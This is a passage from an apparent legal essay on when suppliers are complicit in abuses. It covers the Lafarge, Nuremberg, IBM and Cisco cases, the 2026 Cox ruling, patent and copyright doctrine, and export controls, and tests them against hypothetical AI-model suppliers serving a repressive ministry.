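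*Jugement Lafarge* (2026), by the law firm Gide, argues that this reasoning left almost nothing of the mental element by requiring only that the defendants knew where the money was going. The criticism seems overstated, since knowledge is itself a mental element, and the judges also treated the company's use of intermediaries and disguised payments as evidence of intent. The Court of Cassation had earlier noted that the Syrian subsidiary recorded payments to one intermediary by hand, under the heading "representation fees". Such concealment, like tailoring a product for a customer, can show what a company knew.

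All the defendants appealed on 28 April. *The Lafarge case* (2026), a podcast that the Institute for Human Rights and Business released on 3 December, reports that the investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity is still open. Lafarge also pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022, and about 430 Americans of Yazidi descent are suing it there, according to The National (2026).

### What decided the verdicts

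| Supplier | What it supplied | Adapted to the crime? | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch and Weinbacher | Pesticide | No | Convicted | Knowledge |
| Farben directors | Pesticide, through Degesch | No | Acquitted on this charge | No proof of knowledge |
| Peters | Pesticide without its irritant | Apparently | Finally acquitted | No proof that the SS used it to kill |
| Topf engineers | Ovens and ventilation | Yes | Convicted | No useful legal reasoning |
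| Flick | Donations | No | Convicted | Support for an organization he knew was criminal |
| Rasche | Loans | No | Acquitted on this charge | Lending was not a crime |
| Perišić | Military supplies | No | Acquitted on appeal | No specific direction |
| Taylor | Weapons and other support | No | Convicted | Knowledge and effect |
| Van Anraat | Industrial chemical | No | Convicted | Accepted the likely use |
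| Lafarge | Payments | No | Complicity case still open | Knowledge is enough under French law |

These courts repeatedly convicted suppliers of standard goods once they were satisfied that the suppliers knew about the crimes and that the goods had an effect on them. Only the judges in *Perišić* required something close to tailoring, and the same tribunal later rejected that requirement. Tailoring was more useful as evidence of knowledge. Tesch's alleged offer to train SS men and Prüfer's search for gas detectors are both hard to explain unless the men knew about the killing. The cases fit the view that tailoring is evidence better than they fit the popular view.

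Gassing prisoners is plainly a crime, but searching for dissidents may be lawful under the ministry's own laws. To apply these precedents to the ministry's suppliers, prosecutors would have to show that the search contributed to an international crime such as torture or persecution, and that the supplier knew enough about that crime. C's engineers might know every label in the ministry's dataset without knowing what happens to people after their arrest.

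## Lawsuits against IBM and Cisco

The courts that tried Tesch and van Anraat heard evidence and decided what each supplier had known. American judges never reached that stage in the two lawsuits where custom design mattered most. Victims of apartheid sued IBM, and followers of Falun Gong sued Cisco, both under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court for certain violations of international law.

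Neither case reached trial. Before trial, American judges assume that a plaintiff's specific allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The rulings therefore show how much customization would matter if the companies had done what the plaintiffs alleged, but not whether they did.

### Identity documents for apartheid

The apartheid government set aside territories called bantustans for particular black ethnic groups. It treated many black South Africans as citizens of these territories and took away their South African citizenship, which the plaintiffs called denationalization. The plaintiffs sued dozens of companies that had done business with the government, in two complaints known as *Ntsebeza* and *Khulumani*.

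In *Ntsebeza v. Daimler* (2009), U.S. District Judge Shira Scheindlin wrote that doing business with a criminal government is not enough for liability; a company's help must have a substantial effect on a crime. She compared Karl Rasche, the banker whom a Nuremberg tribunal acquitted over loans to SS businesses, with Bruno Tesch, who sold the SS Zyklon B. She reasoned that money and building materials are interchangeable resources, whereas the gas was the means by which the SS killed people. A company that provides the means of a crime meets the act element of liability, even if the criminals could have got help elsewhere.

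Scheindlin associated the means of a crime with goods "specifically designed to kill" or injure. Tesch is an odd example because his gas was an ordinary pesticide. She dealt with this problem by treating a product's legitimate uses as relevant to the mental element. They may show that the seller did not know about the crime, but they do not change what the product did. On that reasoning, a product can be the means of a crime without being customized.

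Customization mattered more when she turned to particular companies. The table shows some of her rulings.

| Company and complaint | Alleged help | Claims she allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler, Ford and General Motors (*Ntsebeza*) | Armoured carriers and other specialized vehicles; names of activists | Apartheid, torture, unlawful killing, cruel treatment |
| Daimler (*Khulumani*) | Military vehicles and parts | Apartheid, unlawful killing |
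| Ford and General Motors (*Khulumani*) | Cars and trucks | None |
| IBM (*Ntsebeza*) | Computers and software for identity documents | Apartheid, denationalization |
| Barclays (*Ntsebeza*) | Racially segregated hiring at the bank | None |

Ford and General Motors had more success against the plaintiffs who described the companies' vehicles as ordinary. Scheindlin held that selling vehicles without "military customization" or any other link to an unlawful purpose did not meet the act element. She let those plaintiffs amend their complaint to match the other group's more specific allegations.

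This comes close to making tailoring a condition of liability, and it is hard to reconcile with her earlier remarks about Zyklon B. Perhaps the difference is that the gas itself killed people, while a truck only takes officers to the killings. But if a company knew that the police were using its trucks in massacres, it is unclear why it should escape liability because the trucks had no armour.

The plaintiffs alleged that IBM had sold computers to the South African government and several bantustans, and that its employees had helped develop software to produce identity documents and carry out denationalization. Scheindlin pointed out that not every violation of international law involves killing, so a supplier can be complicit without providing a gun or a tank. A record-keeping system can be the means of sorting millions of people by race and taking away their citizenship, and she called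 the customized systems "indispensable" to that violation.

The software also helped the plaintiffs' case on the mental element. Scheindlin found their direct allegations of knowledge "somewhat thin", but IBM had supplied programming expertise as well as machines, so she could plausibly infer that it understood the projects. Claims against a company that had only shipped the machines might have failed at this point. Here she used tailoring as evidence of knowledge, whereas in the ruling on trucks she had used it to decide whether the help counted.

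She also dismissed a claim that IBM had aided cruel treatment. Identity documents might have helped the police find people outside the areas where they were allowed to live, but the computers were not used to mistreat them, and mistreatment did not inevitably follow. Customizing the software therefore connected IBM to what the software did, but not to everything officers did afterwards.

Supplier C, which fine-tunes a model to find dissidents, might have trouble using the same distinction because it looks more like the car companies than like IBM. Scheindlin allowed torture claims against the car companies, whose managers had allegedly given the security forces the names of anti-apartheid activists. She thought the companies undoubtedly knew what would happen to those people. C's model also produces a list of the government's opponents.

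### IBM and the missing purpose

In 2013, the Supreme Court held in *Kiobel* that the Alien Tort Statute does not apply to conduct that takes place entirely abroad. The plaintiffs now had to show that the companies had done something relevant in the United States. By the time they appealed, only Ford and IBM remained as defendants. In the *Appellants' Brief*, the plaintiffs argued that IBM in the United States had provided the customized technology that made denationalization possible.

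The Second Circuit rejected the appeal in *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co.* Cabranes's (2015) opinion for the court considered the allegations against IBM separately. IBM's South African subsidiary, not IBM itself, had allegedly trained officials to use the equipment, so this conduct took place abroad. IBM had bid for a contract to produce passbooks but lost to another company, and Cabranes held that losing a bid does not violate international law.

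The remaining allegation was that IBM had developed a machine and a program in the United States to create identity documents for Bophuthatswana, one of the bantustans, and then transferred the system to its government. Cabranes accepted that designing particular technologies in the United States to facilitate racial separation would be relevant domestic conduct.

Customization helped the plaintiffs here because of which part of the company did the work and where, which has little to do with guilt. A multinational company often sells and services its products through local subsidiaries, while its specialist engineers work at headquarters. Design work can therefore bring a foreign crime within reach of an American court when sales and support would not. Ford's specialized vehicles did not help the plaintiffs in this way because its South African subsidiary had allegedly assembled them, using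 parts mainly from Canada and Britain.

The claim against IBM then failed on the mental element. The Second Circuit requires purpose, and Cabranes concluded that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged, at most, that IBM knew its work might facilitate apartheid. They could not plausibly allege that IBM had developed a system "to collect innocuous population data" for the purpose of taking away black South Africans' citizenship. Cabranes expressly held that even complicity in a crime is not enough for liability if the helper lacked the purpose of facilitating it.

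Cabranes's description of the data is hard to accept, because only two pages earlier he had called identity documents an essential component of racial separation. A population register is innocuous in many countries, but IBM had allegedly designed this one for a territory that existed to separate people by race. The result may still be right under the purpose standard, since IBM could have understood all this and wanted only the fee. But then IBM would have won because of its motive, not because population data is innocuous in other countries.

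### The alleged tailoring of the Golden Shield

The Cisco plaintiffs described much more extensive tailoring. According to their complaint, the Chinese Communist Party began a campaign of *douzheng*, which they translate as "violent struggle", against Falun Gong in 1999 and set up Office 610 to run it. The Party and the police wanted an internet surveillance system that Chinese companies did not yet have the technology to build. In 2001, the police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design, and the company later won several contracts.

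Cisco allegedly connected databases on Falun Gong followers so that national, provincial and city police could use them. Each follower had a "lifetime" profile, which combined the first identification with information from later interrogations and "treatments". Officers could track someone from detection through forced conversion to surveillance after release. Several plaintiffs said that interrogators used the system's information about their relatives to pressure them during torture.

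The system could also detect followers whom the police had not yet identified. Besides the library of signatures, Cisco had allegedly added a tool that it marketed as able to recognize Falun Gong emails, since followers often forwarded pictures to one another. Cisco also helped build a video surveillance network, which officers used to identify people at protests and religious gatherings. It trained police and Office 610 agents to use the customized technology against Falun Gong, and its engineers in San Jose spent years testing, maintaining and expanding the system.

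Cisco's sales material was just as specific. At trade shows in Beijing, the company allegedly handed out brochures describing its services as useful to the *douzheng* of Falun Gong. One of its presentations listed *douzheng* among the main purposes of the Golden Shield.

These allegations differ in what they would prove. Ordinary police forces also want databases that several agencies can search, so the connections between databases might have an innocent explanation. A profile that tracks the forced conversion of a religious believer is much harder to explain. The brochures would be very strong evidence that Cisco knew why the police wanted its help, although they did nothing to help the police find anyone.

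### Effect and knowledge

A federal judge in California, Edward Davila, dismissed the case in 2014. He held that the plaintiffs had not connected the abuses closely enough to the United States, and had not shown that Cisco's help substantially affected those abuses or that Cisco knew it would contribute to them. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed with him on all three points and allowed the claims against the company to proceed.

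On substantial effect, the judges relied on allegations that officials had used the Golden Shield to find each plaintiff and could not have detected them without it. A former Office 610 agent had called the system the "essential means" of managing information about three of the plaintiffs. The judges compared this with Scheindlin's finding that IBM's systems were indispensable to apartheid. They also gave weight to the timing, because China did not then have equivalent tools. None of this reasoning strictly depends on customization, though Cisco's contribution was harder to replace because the company had allegedly built features that did not exist before.

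The judges accepted that the police also used the Golden Shield for some legitimate work, but held that this did not make Cisco's help with persecution any less substantial. As an example, they cited a guesthouse that Charles Taylor had provided to Sierra Leonean rebels, who used it for peace negotiations as well as transferring weapons. They also rejected Cisco's argument that it could rely on a gap in American export rules, which covered police equipment such as batons but not networking products.

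If lawful uses are no defence, B would have to argue that it did not know enough. The allegations about what Cisco knew were unusually detailed. Chinese authorities had allegedly told bidders that their main concern was whether the technology could eliminate Falun Gong. Cisco's internal files referred to Office 610, labour camps and psychiatric facilities. A Cisco training session online in 2012 described Falun Gong followers as "viruses" and "pestilence".

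Other evidence that Cisco knew about the abuses did not involve customization. In seven of the years between 2002 and 2010, its shareholders had proposed resolutions about human rights abuses. Newspapers and the US State Department had also reported on the torture of Falun Gong followers. The Ninth Circuit considered such reports relevant because courts can sometimes infer that a company knew about widely known abuses.

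Cisco would have learned from its alleged work on signatures and profiles how its own products contributed to the police's torture of believers. A seller of standard routers could have read about the torture in the same newspapers as Cisco, but it would not have learned from them that its routers helped the police. It would need to have learned this in some other way, such as by reading the ministry's plans.

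### Why Cisco looked worse than IBM

The Ninth Circuit adopted the knowledge standard, so it did not have to decide whether Cisco had meant to help with the persecution. But the judges wrote in a footnote that the plaintiffs' allegations would probably satisfy the purpose standard too. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had acknowledged in internal files that the Golden Shield was for the *douzheng* of Falun Gong, and had called this a lucrative business opportunity. The judges reasoned that Cisco had benefited from tailoring its software, training and messaging to an illegal goal, because it would not have won the contracts otherwise.

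This seems to conflict with *Balintulo*, in which IBM had also allegedly designed a system for a repressive government. Part of the explanation is that the Cisco plaintiffs had better evidence, including brochures, presentations and internal files that mentioned the persecution by name. Cabranes thought IBM's accusers had simply asserted that it acted purposefully, without facts to make this plausible.

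The products also differed. Governments need population registers for many reasons, but a list of online behaviour typical of Falun Gong believers has little use except to find them. Even if both companies cared only about money, Cisco had allegedly accepted a task much harder to describe without mentioning the persecution.

The courts also disagreed about what purpose means. Under Cabranes's test, IBM had purpose only if it acted in order to advance the government's abuses. The Ninth Circuit relied on an earlier case in which it had found purpose because companies supported a violation and benefited from it. IBM's conduct might have met that looser test, since the company presumably expected to profit from the identity system it designed.

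Under the Second Circuit's approach, Cisco could have argued that seeing persecution as a business opportunity shows that it wanted business rather than persecution. The insulting language about Falun Gong would have made this less convincing. But the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco used the Party's language to win favour with its leaders, which is consistent with caring only about the contracts. Tailoring would have been strong evidence that Cisco knew the goal and worked towards it, but it would not have settled whether that counts as purpose.

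### The Supreme Court's decision

Cisco asked the Supreme Court to consider three questions: whether victims can sue helpers under the Alien Tort Statute, whether a helper's knowledge is enough for liability, and whether victims can sue helpers under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. In January 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), the Court agreed to consider the questions about the two statutes but not the one about knowledge.

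On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on both. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, reasoned as follows about the Alien Tort Statute:

1. The statute gives federal courts the power to hear certain cases, but does not itself give anyone a right to sue.
2. In a 2004 case called *Sosa*, the Court suggested that judges could create a few new rights to sue for violations of international law.
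3. Creating such rights is a job for Congress, particularly because lawsuits over abuses abroad can affect foreign policy.
4. Judges therefore may not create any new ones, and if victims have no right to sue over a violation, they have none to sue someone for aiding it.

Barrett did not rule out suits over three offences that lawyers recognized in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. None of these is likely to help someone whom the police used surveillance software to find.

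The Torture Victim Protection Act does contain a right to sue. Charles Lee, an American plaintiff, had sued Cisco's former chief executive, John Chambers, and another executive, Fredy Cheung, under it. The act covers an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under the authority of a foreign state. Barrett held that it does not cover people who help, because Congress did not mention aiding and abetting and "subjects" implies a closer causal connection to the victim. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented on the older statute but agreed with this result. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both.

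Barrett's reasoning did not depend on whether Cisco had tailored its products. Cisco would have won on these grounds whether it had admitted designing the Golden Shield to persecute Falun Gong or had sold the police only standard routers.

Barrett described the alleged technology only briefly, but Sotomayor devoted several pages to it. Assuming the allegations were true, as judges must at that stage, she wrote that Cisco had knowingly designed a "bespoke" system after its chief executive met China's president and expressed support for the campaign's goals. She wrote that Cisco had promised in its Chinese marketing material to tailor the system to those goals, and that its engineers had built and expanded it from the United States. She added that Cisco had not disputed before the Court that international law makes people liable for aiding such abuses.

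Sotomayor also argued that a helper can subject someone to torture without inflicting it. Her examples include a company that sets up a torture chamber and an informant who supplies personal information so that the torturer can "tailor the torture to the victim's weaknesses". The plaintiffs made an accusation against Cisco similar to the informant example, saying that interrogators had used details about their families. But the company that sets up the chamber need not have made anything to order.

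### What plaintiffs can still try

Congress could give victims a right to sue companies that help foreign governments abuse them, as it already has for some acts of terrorism. The torture act still covers people who order torture, so an executive who gave such an order could be liable, but it no longer covers executives who only sell the equipment. Some earlier lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute ended in multimillion-dollar settlements, and victims now have less bargaining power to obtain them.

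Some plaintiffs are suing suppliers of ordinary components. Kohanets (2025), in *Ukrainian citizens file five lawsuits against US chipmakers whose products were found*, reported on suits over chips in Russian and Iranian drones that had attacked Ukraine. Another group of Ukrainians is suing Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment. According to Kurs' *Ukrainians sue tech company over use of its equipment by Russian army*, they filed *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti* in a federal court in New York on 11 August 2026, seeking more than $75 million plus punitive damages.

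The plaintiffs include injured civilians and relatives of people killed by Russian drones. They allege that Russian forces used Ubiquiti's long-range wireless equipment to run the communications network behind the attacks. TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families over claims its tech powered Russian battlefield* reported in August that Ubiquiti had not responded to the suit or commented publicly, and that no American or European authority had charged it.

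The main allegations against Ubiquiti do not appear to include customization. In Hunterbrook's *Ubiquiti*, a Ukrainian communications officer says the equipment was made for regular people and was "basically plug-and-play", with plenty of tutorials on YouTube. Hunterbrook is not a neutral source, since an affiliated fund trades on its investigations, but describing the product as standard does not make Ubiquiti look worse.

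The plaintiffs focus on what Ubiquiti knew and what it continued to do. *U.S. Tech Company Ubiquiti Sued for Allegedly Supplying Russia's Human Safari Drone*, by their law firm DiCello Levitt, alleges that Ubiquiti received repeated warnings that smugglers were taking its devices to Russia, had data showing where the devices were operating, and still provided firmware updates and technical support that kept them working. Such maintenance can help a user a great deal even if every other customer gets the same updates.

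Ubiquiti's position is therefore close to B's, but B sells directly to the ministry and can refuse, while Ubiquiti's equipment allegedly reached Russian forces through smugglers. Ubiquiti could reply that it never chose these users. The plaintiffs answer that it could have acted once it knew about them. DiCello Levitt's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of refusing to cut off smugglers whom others had exposed, to build a kill switch into its firmware, or to disable Russian military equipment remotely.

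These accusations sound more like a claim about an unsafe product than one about complicity in a war crime. Plaintiffs usually object that a company tailored its product for an abuser, but here they object that Ubiquiti did not adapt its product once it knew who was using it. To win on this point, they would probably have to show that the safeguards would have worked. A location-based shutoff might also disconnect Ukrainians near a moving front line, and Russian forces might find a way to hide their devices' locations.

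## Tailoring as legal proof of intent

American judges never settled whether a company must intend a foreign government's abuses, or only know about them, to be liable for helping. In patent and copyright cases, judges deciding whether a seller is liable for what its customers do often start by asking whether the product has any lawful use. If it has none, they may presume that the seller intended the unlawful use.

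### A burner without a chimney

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention. In 1871 a federal court in Connecticut decided in *Wallace v. Holmes* whether a firm could avoid infringing a patent by selling only part of the invention. The patent covered the combination of an oil lamp's burner and glass chimney. The defendants made nearly identical burners and left their customers to buy the chimneys elsewhere.

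Judge Woodruff held the firm liable. The burner was useless without a chimney, so the firm knew for certain that its customers would complete the patented lamp. It had no agreement with any chimney maker, but he treated each sale as a proposal that the buyer add a chimney, and each purchase as consent. He also reasoned that if the firm were not liable, the patent's owners would have to track down and sue individual lamp users over very small sums.

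The firm sold the same burner nationwide. Like the factory that sells identical thumbscrews from a catalogue, it had adapted its product to an unlawful use but not to any particular client.

Later judges turned Woodruff's inference into a presumption. In a 1912 case about a duplicating machine patent, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a seller who merely supposes that a buyer will infringe is not liable. But someone who sells an article fit only for infringement is presumed to intend it. Sellers of general-purpose goods had more protection. In *Edison Electric Light Co. v. Peninsular Light, Power & Heat Co.* (1899), a federal court in Michigan held that a seller of common merchandise is not responsible for a buyer's unlawful use just because it knows what the buyer intends. The appeal judges cleared a company that had generated the electricity, because electricity has many uses and nothing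 showed that the company intended an infringing one (opinion reproduced by vLex).

Congress wrote these rules into the Patent Act in 1952. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Infringement of patent*, someone who sells a part of a patented invention is liable for contributory infringement if three conditions hold:

- The part is a material part of the invention.
- The seller knows that it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing the patent.
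- It is not a staple article, an ordinary commodity with substantial noninfringing uses.

Adaptation is therefore not enough by itself to establish liability. Engineers who build a part without knowing what it is for are not liable, and neither is a seller whose specially made part has substantial lawful uses. A separate rule covers anyone who actively induces infringement, whatever they sell.

Congress set an even stricter test for parts exported for assembly abroad. The exporter must know that it has specially adapted the part and also intend that someone will combine it with the others. If knowingly adapting a part always proved intent, Congress would have had little reason to add the intent requirement.

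### From video recorders to internet access

The Supreme Court brought the staple-article doctrine into copyright law in *Sony* (1984). Film studios had sued Sony because people could use its Betamax video recorder to copy broadcasts. The Court ruled for Sony, five votes to four, because the recorder was capable of substantial noninfringing uses, mainly recording a programme to watch later. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, suggests that the children's television host Mr. Rogers may have decided the case by testifying that he was happy for families to record his show.

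Two companies that distributed file-sharing software later relied on *Sony*. Film studios alleged that 90 per cent of the works on one network were under copyright, but people could also use the software to share old books and music that bands gave away. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a product's lawful uses do not protect a company that distributes it with the aim of promoting infringement. *Sony* had only stopped judges from presuming that aim from the product itself.

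The justices found plenty of other evidence of intent. According to the text of the opinion on FindLaw, both companies had pursued former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The last two facts would not have been enough by themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court added that ordinary technical support or product updates would not have been enough either.

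Marketing matters more in copyright law than it does on a causal view of complicity. A brochure that presents a product as a tool for infringement can prove what the seller wanted, even if it adds nothing to what the product can do. If judges applied the same rule to surveillance, Cisco's alleged brochures about the struggle against Falun Gong would have counted heavily against the company even if its routers were entirely standard.

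The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement and cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

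On 25 March 2026 the Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that only inducement or a service tailored to infringement can prove the intent needed for liability. Knowledge of infringement does not prove that intent, even combined with a failure to act. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies when their users infringe copyright.

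This is close to a legal version of the popular view of tailoring. If the same rule applied to repression, Supplier B, which sells its standard model to a ministry it knows is hunting dissidents, would have a strong defence. But Supplier C, which fine-tunes its model for the hunt, might have one too, because Thomas defined a tailored service as one not capable of substantial lawful uses.

Thomas did not keep strictly to this definition. He also wrote that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier", which seems to use the word in its ordinary sense. A company could make infringement easier by altering a service that still had many lawful uses. Ochoa points out that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's concurring opinion in *Grokster*, which Thomas cited for the test, does not contain the word "tailored" and represented the views of only three justices. Lower courts will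 have to decide whether a product counts as tailored to infringement if its design makes infringement easier but it also has other uses.

### Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected Thomas's rule. She argued that the Court's earlier cases had not ruled out liability for aiding and abetting, which also requires intent but lets judges infer it from sufficiently specific knowledge. In her example, someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. The law can treat the giver as intending to help, even if the giver did not want anyone shot.

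Cox did not know enough to support that inference. A notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served hospitals, military bases or smaller internet providers with thousands of customers.

B, by contrast, has one client, has read the client's plans, and knows who will do the searching. Under Sotomayor's approach, a court could infer that B intended to help, although B would argue that selling access to a language model is routine and that it could not be certain what the officers would do. Under Thomas's approach, B's detailed knowledge would not matter unless B had also encouraged the hunt.

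### Sugar, morphine and telephone calls

Long before the internet, criminal courts had to decide when a seller was complicit in a buyer's crime. In *Falcone* (1940), the Second Circuit reversed the conspiracy convictions of people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. Judge Learned Hand held that a seller joins a conspiracy only if he in some sense makes the venture his own, which takes more than making a normal profit from a buyer he knows to be a criminal. The Supreme Court affirmed on the narrower ground that the evidence did not show that the sellers knew about the conspiracy.

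Three years later, in *Direct Sales*, the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had supplied morphine to a small-town doctor in South Carolina. By the end, he was buying at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, roughly 300 times what an average doctor needed (at most about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year). The company had encouraged large orders with discounts, and federal officials had warned it that doctors convicted of drug offences were buying from it.

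The Court distinguished morphine from sugar because morphine is dangerous and the law restricts its sale. These facts made it easier to prove that the company knew what the doctor was doing and meant to help him. But the tablets were standard, and the evidence of the company's intent was how much it sold and how it promoted the sales.

*People v. Lauria* (1967), a Californian case, concerned a telephone answering service. Lauria knew that some of his customers were prostitutes and took their messages anyway. The judges refused to let prosecutors try him for conspiracy, but described several circumstances in which a court could infer a supplier's intent from knowledge:

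- The supplier has a stake in the crime, for example because it charges criminals inflated prices.
- The product or service has no legitimate use.
- The buyer orders far more than any lawful business would need, or criminals make up a large share of the supplier's trade.

C's fine-tuned model might meet the second condition. B could meet the others without tailoring anything, for instance by charging the ministry triple for accounts used by its political police. Charging extra because the work is shameful is some evidence of a supplier's intent, even if every customer gets the same software.

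### Indifferent platforms and pistols for cartels

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms recommended the group's posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The algorithms matched any content to any users likely to be interested, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the companies gave Islamic State special treatment or had any close connection to the attack.

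Fine-tuning a model for one ministry is special treatment, so C could not easily claim to be indifferent. But the Court did not require special treatment for liability. It accepted that a company might aid an attack by providing a routine service in an unusual way or by selling especially dangerous goods, and cited *Direct Sales* as a comparison.

Mexico came closer to alleging tailoring in its suit against Smith & Wesson and other American gun companies. It claimed that they designed and marketed some guns, including military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names or images from Mexican history, to appeal to drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that many law-abiding Americans also buy the rifles, and that the pistols might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

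Mexico also had trouble connecting the manufacturers to particular crimes. As Sotomayor explained in *Cox*, they sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. C cannot use either argument, because it sells directly to the ministry and nobody else wants a model trained on that ministry's verdicts about who is a dissident.

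### The model or the delivered version

C might still fall outside the definition of tailoring in *Cox*, depending on what a court counts as the product. Suppose C starts with a general model that banks and schools also use. C then trains an adapter, a small file of additional weights, on posts that the ministry has labelled as dissent. The ministry receives the general model and the adapter together. The combined model is much better at finding dissidents, but it can still translate letters and summarize reports.

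| What the court treats as the product | Substantial lawful uses? | Tailored as *Cox* defines it? |
|---|---|---|
| The general model | Yes | No |
| The delivered version, judged by what it can do | Yes | No |
| The delivered version, judged by what the ministry does with it | No, if the ministry uses it only for the hunt | Yes |
| The adapter | Almost none | Yes |

C's conduct is the same in every row. The third row is hard to reconcile with *Sony*, which held that a product need only be capable of substantial lawful uses. C's accusers would therefore do best to focus on the adapter.

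Patent cases about software support judging a component separately from the product that contains it. In *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009), the appeals court for patent cases considered a tool for choosing dates in Microsoft's Outlook. Outlook had many lawful uses, but the judges looked at the date-picker separately. The court had explained in an earlier case that a seller could otherwise escape liability by putting an infringing component inside a larger product.

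*Cox* itself supports the opposite view. Sotomayor complained that, under Thomas's rule, a provider could sell a connection without being liable to a company it knew ran a website that hosted only pirated material. If the product were that one connection, it would seem to have no lawful use, so her complaint makes sense only if the product is internet access in general. C could argue by analogy that its product is a language model. But C has added a component for finding dissidents, whereas the provider in her example has not modified the connection.

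I think a court should look at what the supplier added, whether or not the addition is a separate file. C could instead have adjusted the weights throughout the model, leaving no adapter to examine. It would be better to compare the model before and after C's work. If the model now finds 900 of 1,000 dissident posts, up from 600, and is no better at anything else, C has added an ability with essentially one use. The same comparison would detect tailoring by a supplier that wrote the ministry detailed instructions for finding the posts instead of fine-tuning the model.

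A tailoring test would not cover B, which added nothing to its standard model. If that model already found 900 posts, B could knowingly provide the same ability as C without tailoring its product, however the court defined tailoring.

### Applying these rules to grave abuses

Judges had particular reasons for protecting knowing sellers in copyright cases. In *Grokster* they wanted to leave "breathing room for innovation", and in *Cox* Thomas was reluctant to expand a form of liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act. American law differs even in the neighbouring area of trademarks, where Ochoa notes that a manufacturer can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing.

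The staple-article doctrine would also have given Bruno Tesch, who sold Zyklon B to the SS, a good defence, because the pesticide had an obvious lawful use. The doctrine has protected sellers of video recorders from copyright liability, and it would be strange to extend it to someone who knowingly supplies a mass murderer.

The presumption about goods with no lawful use is easier to transfer. If a supplier knowingly makes something that is useful only for persecuting people, a court can reasonably ask it for another explanation. But a product's lawful uses do not prove its supplier innocent, and under *Grokster* judges can consider any other evidence of intent. The presumption also does little to show whether C is morally worse than B, because a judge who presumes intent from a product has already assumed that intent matters.

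*Lauria* is probably the most useful of these cases for human rights because the judges considered how serious the crime was. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, and they held that knowledge alone could not prove that Lauria intended to further it. They left open whether knowledge could prove intent for some felonies, and thought that suppliers have a much stronger duty to dissociate themselves from serious crimes. A company that knows its client tortures the people it finds has far more reason to withdraw than Lauria did.

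## Export rules that turn on special design

Courts judge suppliers after the harm has happened, but export officials have to decide beforehand whether to allow a sale. Their rules therefore rely on what they can check at that point: what a product can do, what its maker designed it for, who is buying it and what the seller knows. Whether a company obeyed these rules does not by itself settle whether it was complicit in repression. But the rules show what happens when governments try to make special design a test that exporters can apply.

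### The Wassenaar lists

Many of these rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 governments agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. The lists bind companies only once governments write them into national law, and each government decides which exports to license. In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the lists.

One entry covers tools for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, which secretly takes data from a phone or computer. The other covers systems that monitor internet traffic on the scale of a national network. To be covered, such a system must analyse the traffic, extract messages and data about them, and index what it extracts. Its maker must also have specially designed it both to search by personal details, such as a name, an email address or membership of a group, and to map who is connected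 to whom.

Neither entry depends on whether the supplier adapted the product for a client or on what the client will do with it. A company that sells the same national surveillance system to twenty governments needs permission for each sale. A custom program for finding dissidents may not need permission if it does no indexing.

Customization matters more under the lists' General Software Note, which exempts mass-market software. The software must be on general sale without restriction, and users must be able to install it without substantial help from the supplier. A program that the supplier's engineers have to fit to a ministry's databases would not qualify. The reason for the exemption is presumably practical, since governments can hardly control what anyone can buy. Still, the line it draws between neutral assistance and tailored help is roughly the same as in the popular view. The note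 does not exempt encryption software, which has its own rules, and software that no entry describes needs no exemption.

### "Specially designed" in American law

The American definition of "specially designed" appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, a section of the Commerce Department's export regulations. It matters only where an entry on the department's control list uses the phrase, and it works in two steps:

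1. The definition catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. It also catches parts, accessories and software for use with a listed item.
2. It then releases a part, accessory or piece of software that meets any of six conditions. For example, the item may be an ordinary screw, or do the same job as a part already in use in an unlisted product. Its maker may also have developed it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

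The regulations illustrate the first step with a garage door opener. Someone could use its coded signal to set off a bomb, but its short range and simple coding suit garages, so it is not specially designed for detonating explosives. A device with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed for that purpose. The opener would still fall outside this definition even if the seller knew that a buyer was planning a bombing.

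The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* explains that only the first step of the test applies to complete products.

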